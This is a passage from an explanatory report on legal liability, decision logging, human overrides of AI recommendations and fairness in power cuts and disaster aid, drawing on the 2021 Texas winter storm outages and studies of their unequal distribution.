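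The ruling covered two disputes, neither of which involved AI. In one, San Antonio's electricity company objected to how ERCOT had handled prices and unpaid bills from the February 2021 winter storm. In the other, Panda Power claimed that it had spent $2.2 billion on new power stations because ERCOT had published misleading forecasts of an electricity shortage. The second is relevant to AI because ERCOT now produces some of its forecasts with machine learning. On the majority's reasoning, ERCOT's immunity would presumably apply however it produced a forecast.

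Immunity left other forms of accountability in place. After the 2021 storm, ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive, and the legislature changed how the state chooses the board. The majority relied on the commission's oversight as a substitute for lawsuits. Oversight can work when the regulator investigates thoroughly, but it does not compensate an injured patient. ERCOT's immunity does not automatically extend to its vendors, so a vendor may become the only defendant worth suing.

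Emergency agencies have broad protection too. The main federal disaster law bars claims based on an agency's "discretionary function", meaning decisions that involve judgment or policy, and California's emergency law contains a similar rule. Choosing to use an AI to draw evacuation zones would probably count as discretionary. Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 Berkovitz decision, federal staff have no discretion when a rule specifies exactly what they must do. If a federal agency's rules required two people to confirm every evacuation area and its staff skipped this step, its immunity would be less secure. Unfortunately, this means an agency can reduce its legal exposure by writing vaguer rules.

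### What a decision log can settle

Investigators, courts and regulators need a record of what happened. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, which uses a language model to turn disaster warnings into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. In interviews, city staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In a pilot, Lim therefore logged every recommendation with the time, model version and data sources. The system sent a case to a city employee, with this information attached, when its confidence was too low or a recommendation broke a rule.

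Lim reports that logging increased trust among the staff, whose average rating was 4.4 out of 5. That single figure does not show how much trust rose or whether the logs caused the increase. Trust ratings also don't measure whether the staff's question was answered. The log lets people reconstruct a recommendation, but someone still has to decide who is responsible for it.

In the hospital case, a log like this might show that the AI made its recommendation at 14:02:10 from a network record last updated at 09:00, and that the operator accepted it at 14:03:00. Engineers could then run the same version of the AI with the corrected record. If it no longer recommended opening the switch, they would have good evidence that the missing entry caused the error. With a language model, they would have to repeat the run many times because its answers vary. If it made the dangerous recommendation in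 90 of 100 runs with the old record and in 5 of 100 with the corrected one, the record would be the main cause, though not the only one.

Flaws in the training data are much harder to trace. Ryan and colleagues consider it impossible to prove that a problem in the training data caused a poor prediction, because the model is a black box. Developers can retrain a model without the suspect data and compare results, but the new model will differ in other ways too.

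A log of accepted recommendations also cannot show what the operator noticed or understood during those 50 seconds. It may not even show what was on the screen, unless the company records that too. No log can show whether 50 seconds was a reasonable amount of time, because that depends on the duties of the role, the workload and what competent colleagues would have done.

If the vendor holds the log, the grid company may have to ask its opponent in a lawsuit for evidence. A log that reveals tampering, such as the one in TwinGridShield, helps only if someone preserves it. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer to bring a product liability claim. A company could therefore lawfully delete important evidence before the injured person's lawyer asks for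 it.

If managers use detailed logs mainly to discipline people, operators may stop reporting near misses. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which staff can report safety problems without fear of blame. The panel on the Iberian blackout similarly investigated causes without assigning liability.

### Overriding a correct recommendation

Now suppose the AI is right. It recommends moving power away from a line that supplies the hospital because the line is about to overload. The operator rejects the recommendation because of a phone report that a switch needed for the move is stuck. The phone report was wrong. The line disconnects, and the hospital loses power.

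The operator is again one of the causes, and this time the log records them rejecting advice that would have prevented the harm. That looks worse than accepting bad advice, even though it may have been the better decision. Ryan and colleagues describe the same difficulty for doctors, who may have to answer for the result whether they follow an AI or ignore it.

An experiment about medical decisions suggests how the public might judge operators who accept or reject an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor. These results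 come from written scenarios about doctors and may not apply to grid operators, but they give operators a reason to expect more blame when they depart from both the AI's advice and normal practice.

Judging an override by its outcome is particularly unfair when the AI is usually right. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong, and a telephone warning accompanies half of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, about 125 will come with a warning, of which 25 will be wrong and about 100 right. An operator who overrides the AI after every warning will therefore be wrong four times out of five. This policy is still worthwhile if a bad switching action does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is plausible when a hospital is at stake.

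A company that disciplines operators for needless overrides would punish most of these sound decisions. Operators would also learn to protect themselves. If the penalty for a needless override is three times the penalty for accepting a bad recommendation, and p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, an operator who cares only about avoiding punishment will override only when

p > 3(1 − p)

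So p has to exceed 75%. The operator would accept a recommendation 70% likely to be wrong, and the company's own disciplinary policy would have removed much of the benefit of human oversight.

A fairer review would judge the operator only on what they knew at the time. The company can help by letting operators record a brief reason, such as "crew reports stuck switch", and by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as closely as the rejected ones. In this case, the review should also find out why the telephone report was wrong, because the next operator may receive the same incorrect report.

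## Fairness in power cuts, restoration and rescue

When electricity is short, keeping a hospital supplied means disconnecting someone else. An AI that recommends which districts lose power, or which ones repair crews reach first, therefore distributes harm and help among people. Two standards of fairness apply to it, and it can meet either one without meeting the other. Equal accuracy means that the system's errors are about as common for one group as for another. Fair allocation means that each group's share of harm and help is justifiable to the people affected.

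### Equal accuracy and unequal help

Suppose an earthquake traps 100 households in each of two districts. In the first district, 80 households still have working phones and send a message asking for help. In the second, only 20 do. A message classifier is equally accurate for both districts, recognising 90% of the requests from each, so it passes on 72 from the first and 18 from the second. If coordinators send crews in proportion to these numbers, the first district gets four times as much help for the same need.

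An overall accuracy figure can also hide whether a model tends to miss damage or to report damage that isn't there. Suppose a storm destroys 200 of the 1,000 homes in each of two towns, and a damage model classifies 90% of homes correctly in both. In one town, all 100 errors are destroyed homes that the model missed, so half the families who need help may not get it. In the other, all 100 are intact homes that it flagged as destroyed, which wastes inspectors' time.

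Forecast accuracy can also differ between districts without making power cuts unequal. A load forecaster might be off by 8% in a mountain district and 2% in a city. If the operator cuts power to each district in turn for two hours, both lose the same number of hours, because the rotation doesn't use the forecast.

*The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) detected the February blackouts from satellite images of lights at night, using a statistical threshold rather than AI. The method's errors had almost no correlation with a county's share of minority residents (−0.05) or low-income residents (−0.02), but the outages it detected were very unevenly distributed. The method was also less accurate in counties with fewer than eight people per square mile. An agency that used it to decide where to send help could pass a test for racial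 bias and still overlook rural households.

### One crew and two feeders

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to the surrounding streets. Suppose a storm damages two of them, each repair takes two hours, and only one crew is available. Feeder A has 2,000 customers. Feeder B has 300, of whom 40 depend on medical equipment at home, and nobody on A is known to. The total outage in customer-hours is

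A first: 2,000 × 2 + 300 × 4 = 5,200

B first: 300 × 2 + 2,000 × 4 = 8,600

Repairing A first is clearly better if every customer counts the same. Now let each medically dependent customer count as w others. Repairing B first saves everyone on B two hours and costs everyone on A two hours, so it is better only if

260 + 40w > 2,000

This gives w > 43.5, so B goes first only if each medically dependent customer counts as more than about 44 others.

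The value of w is a public choice about whose hours matter more, and no engineering calculation can determine it. The choice stays hidden in an optimisation program unless somebody states it. A program that simply minimises customer-hours uses a weight of 1, even if its developers never discussed the question.

A constant weight is also a crude measure of harm. If a breathing machine's battery lasts three hours, a two-hour outage may do no harm, but a four-hour outage may kill. If the battery lasts six hours, the order of repairs makes no medical difference. The best plan might be to take portable batteries to the 40 homes and repair A first, but a program that only ranks repairs can't produce that plan.

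### Who lost power in Texas

The winter storm of February 2021 left more than 4.5 million Texas customers without power. Much of the outage was deliberate load shedding, which local companies carried out on ERCOT's orders. The studies of who lost power examine these conventional decisions, along with equipment failures, not AI.

Shah compared night-time brightness during the storm with the previous year's, in squares about 450 metres across, and matched the results to census areas that mostly have fewer than 2,000 people. In the fifth of areas with the highest minority share, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. Overall, Shah puts the risk of losing power in minority areas at 1.5 to 3 times that in white ones. A similar analysis, which UMass Amherst announced soon after the storm, gave a figure of four times. The method agreed well with the Austin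 utility's own records but missed about a quarter of the places in Houston where sensors recorded an outage.

*Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in how long outages lasted, based on telephone interviews with 753 households in eight metropolitan areas. After adjustment for income, housing and other factors, outages averaged 58.6 hours for Black householders and 34.8 hours for white householders, a difference of 68% (95% confidence interval roughly 35% to 112%). Households with children also had longer outages than those without (45.7 hours compared with 34.3). Only 81 of the households were Black, and the interviews took place five months after the storm, so people may have misremembered.

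The evidence on income is less consistent. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, used mobile-phone activity as a stand-in for outages in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. In the 106 hardest-hit of its 786 census tracts, the median household income was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county. But recovery time did not differ significantly by income or by the share of Black residents. Phone activity can also fall because people leave home or stay off icy roads, and it does not show whether an outage was a deliberate cut or the result of broken lines. Shah found that 22% to 24% of people lost power at every income level statewide, and that wealthier areas with many minority residents had the highest estimated risk.

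Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, obtained the Austin utility's records for one morning at the height of the crisis. Downtown, 8% of customers had lost power, compared with 62% to 77% in two neighbouring East Austin postcodes that were historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. But 89% to 100% of customers in some wealthy suburbs had also lost power, and outages across the city had no statistically significant relationship with income. The evidence for a racial gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for an income gap, though none of these studies establishes what caused the racial gap.

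Hours without power also don't fully measure harm. More than 1,400 people sought emergency care for carbon monoxide poisoning during the outages, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*. Black, Hispanic and Asian Texans made up 57% of the population but 72% of the reported poisonings. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes lost power or water. Losing either was associated with a mortality rate 0.13% higher (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.23%, presumably all in percentage points). This supports giving medically dependent people extra weight, but does not show whether that weight should be 10 or 100.

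An AI model that learned from operators' past decisions would probably repeat any pattern in those decisions, even if its data did not mention race.

### Bias in maps of damage and need

Researchers have found bias in machine-learning maps that could guide aid. *Under the Radar* (Kondmann and Zhu, 2021) estimated poverty and electricity access in Indian villages from night-time lights, using linear regression and random forest, a machine-learning method. It then compared villages from disadvantaged communities with otherwise similar ones. For scheduled castes, a group that has historically faced severe discrimination, the maps underestimated poverty and overestimated electrification, which makes their villages look less in need of help than they are.

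There is less evidence about disaster damage. *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning* (Soden and Wageanar, 2019) called for a much more careful assessment of such harms in disaster work. The drone deployments after Hurricanes Debby and Helene don't provide this evidence. There is no accuracy figure for those buildings, so nobody can compare the model's errors in richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

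A reliable comparison needs many ground inspections. Suppose a model misses 20% of destroyed homes in one group of neighbourhoods and 30% in another. Inspectors would need to check about 290 destroyed homes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The two hurricane deployments covered only 415 buildings in total, across all levels of damage.

Some researchers try to remove bias during training. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) describes a model that predicts economic damage from floods in Bangladesh, to help decide who gets aid first. Training rewards the model for accurate predictions and penalises it if its internal representation of a place reveals the district. The stated aim is to make predictions independent of district.

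This could remove a bias that comes from poor records. But if one district really suffered five times as much flood damage as another, fully independent predictions would hide the difference, and the worse-hit district would receive too little aid. A setting controls how strongly training enforces independence, and choosing it is another decision about fairness that looks like a technical detail. The method equalises only the predictions, so someone still has to decide how much aid a given amount of damage should bring.

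### Four rules for sharing cuts and repairs

Each of the common allocation rules treats the two feeders differently.

| Rule | Choice for the two feeders | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest customer-hours | A first | Small and remote places wait longest in every storm |
| Priority to the worst off | B first, if medical need counts | One hard case can delay help to thousands |
| Equal rotation | A first in one storm, B first in the next | Equal hours can do very unequal harm |
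| Legally protected sites | No preference, since neither feeder has a hospital | Neighbours on the same circuit are spared too |

The rule of **fewest customer-hours** without power is close to what companies already do. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) describes crews restoring the high-voltage network first and then the areas where they can quickly recover a lot of demand, with priority for hospitals and other critical services. The rule limits the total outage and is easy to audit. But if B is always the smaller feeder, its customers come last after every storm, and a good average outage time will not show this.

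**Priority to the worst off.** This rule needs a definition of "worst off". If only hours count, the longest wait is four hours whichever feeder the crew repairs first, so the two options tie. A stricter version, leximin, improves the worst outcome first, then the second worst, and so on. Applied to individual customers, it favours A, because 300 people would then wait four hours instead of 2,000. Leximin favours B only if the measure of hardship includes medical need.

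The network can also limit how equally power can be shared. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three households that each need 2 kilowatts when only 4 are available. If the company could connect any two at a time, each could have power two-thirds of the time. But household 2 receives its power through household 1, so household 1 must be on whenever household 2 is. The worst-off household can then have power at most half the time, which is achieved by keeping household 1 on and alternating between the other two. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard for large networks, but the paper provides an efficient approximation for networks that branch like a tree.

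The objection to giving the worst off strict priority is strongest for repairs. If a crew needs 12 hours to reconnect one remote farm, thousands of other customers could wait all day for that crew. Limiting the extra delay to others would help, but setting that limit is another public choice.

Equal rotation is easy to explain and hard to manipulate. But taking turns on repairs across two similar storms would result in 13,800 customer-hours without power, compared with 10,400 if A went first both times. An outage of the same length is also more dangerous for a patient whose equipment needs mains power than for a healthy adult in a new flat.

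Rotation fails when the shortage is too large. If a share s of demand has to be off at any time, and a share p is on circuits the company will not disconnect, the remaining customers are without power for a share of the time equal to

s / (1 − p)

If half the demand is protected and cuts rotate evenly among the other customers, a 20% shortage means each of them is without power 40% of the time. With a 43% shortage, the figure is 86%, which leaves little room to rotate. In Austin, 43% of customers were without power on the morning that Skibell and Lee examined. They report that the ordered cuts were so large that many Texas power companies left some neighbourhoods off until the crisis ended.

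**Legally protected sites.** Texas law gives priority to areas with critical facilities such as hospitals, police stations and water treatment plants. A circuit that supplies a hospital may also supply hundreds of nearby homes and offices, which keep their power too. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that these neighbours are "essentially freeloading". She also said that circuits without critical sites tend to have more low-income residents. Officials in East Austin traced the area's lack of such facilities to the city's history of segregation.

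This mechanism probably explains part of the contrast between downtown and East Austin, but not most of the statewide racial gap. Shah found that a critical facility reduced an area's chance of losing power by only about 16%. Silverstein recommends dividing the network into smaller circuits, so that a company can keep the hospital's power on without also supplying its whole district, and can rotate cuts among everyone else. Lists of protected customers may also omit people treated at home, such as the 40 on feeder B.

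### What fairness costs in efficiency

de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, review a standard measure of this cost, the price of fairness:

(U − F) / U

where U is the total benefit under the most efficient plan and F is the total under the fairer one. For a harm such as customer-hours lost, the subtraction is reversed. Choosing B first therefore has a price of (8,600 − 5,200) / 5,200, or 65%. De Carvalho and colleagues found that studies seldom report this figure, so there is no reliable typical price.

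Most methods that build fairness into load shedding and restoration use conventional optimisation, not AI, though the same constraints could apply to an AI's proposals. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) limits inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every location loses the same share of its supply and approaches 1 when one of many locations bears the whole cut. If one of four districts loses 40% and the others nothing, the coefficient is 0.75. In the paper's case studies, the method spread cuts that would otherwise have fallen on a few locations, though according to its conclusion the total cut may increase marginally. The coefficient is also 0 if every district loses 40%, so it must be combined with a limit on the total cut.

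*Fairly Extreme* (2023) makes the required degree of fairness adjustable when a program minimises outages on a damaged grid. If p₁ to pₙ are the cuts in n districts, the constraint is

(1 − ε + ε√n) · √(p₁² + … + pₙ²) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

The constraint allows any division of cuts at ε = 0 and only equal cuts at ε = 1. Cuts of 30 and 10 megawatts in two districts meet it if ε is at most about 0.64. An operator can raise ε in steps and see how much each increase worsens the overall result, but de Carvalho and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear basis for choosing the value of ε.

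Mao and colleagues separate two aims that the other methods tend to merge. Horizontal fairness means giving every location a similar share of the electricity it needs. Vertical fairness means giving more weight to locations with more vulnerable residents. Their program first finds a horizontally fair plan. It then reduces the worst vulnerability-weighted shortfall while guaranteeing each location a set fraction of the service it would get under the first plan. A cap can limit the extra cost.

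On a standard 33-node test network over 24 hours, some of the resulting plans met the benchmarks for both kinds of fairness and cost less than the horizontally fair plan. The plan that ignores fairness has the lowest cost by definition. Pursuing fairness more strongly did not always raise the cost, partly because locations differed in how much electricity they needed.

The more practical finding is that the remedy for unfairness depends on its cause. If a damaged line cuts an area off, only an earlier repair can help it. If areas are already connected but there is too little power, the operator can share it differently without changing the repair schedule. The two feeders have the first problem, which is why fairness requires a large trade-off there. The results come from a simulation that used illustrative vulnerability scores and assumed that all damage was known at the start, so they do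 not show how large the trade-off would be after a real storm.

### Who should set the weights

A utility regulator or an elected body should set the weights, because the people affected can question either one in public. The grid company should calculate what each option would cost, and doctors and patients should advise on how quickly an outage becomes dangerous. The company should not choose the weights alone, because if its performance target counts customer-hours, a weight of 1 makes its results look best.

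Regulators can also choose badly. A hearing full of people from feeder A might give too little weight to the 40 medically dependent customers, who are a small minority. A guaranteed minimum, such as a portable battery within two hours, would protect them better than a weight alone. Regulators also have to choose before the storm, since nobody can hold a hearing while a crew waits for instructions.

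A safety case is a good place to record the decision. In the BIG argument, the ethics part sets out how the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, can understand and accept the trade-offs, as Habli and colleagues explain. For the two feeders, a hypothetical record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Fewest customer-hours, with each medically dependent customer counting as 50 |
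| Decision-maker | State utility commission, after a public hearing |
| Cost | 3,400 additional customer-hours in this case |
| Point at which the choice changes | A weight of 43.5 |
| Main data source | Register of customers with medical equipment |
| Review after each storm | Hours lost and medical emergencies, by district, income and race |

The register needs as much scrutiny as the weight. With a weight of 50, B goes first by a narrow margin. If six of the 2,000 customers on feeder A depend on medical equipment but never registered, counting them would put A first. The safety case therefore needs evidence on how many such people the register misses, and whether it misses more in some neighbourhoods than in others.
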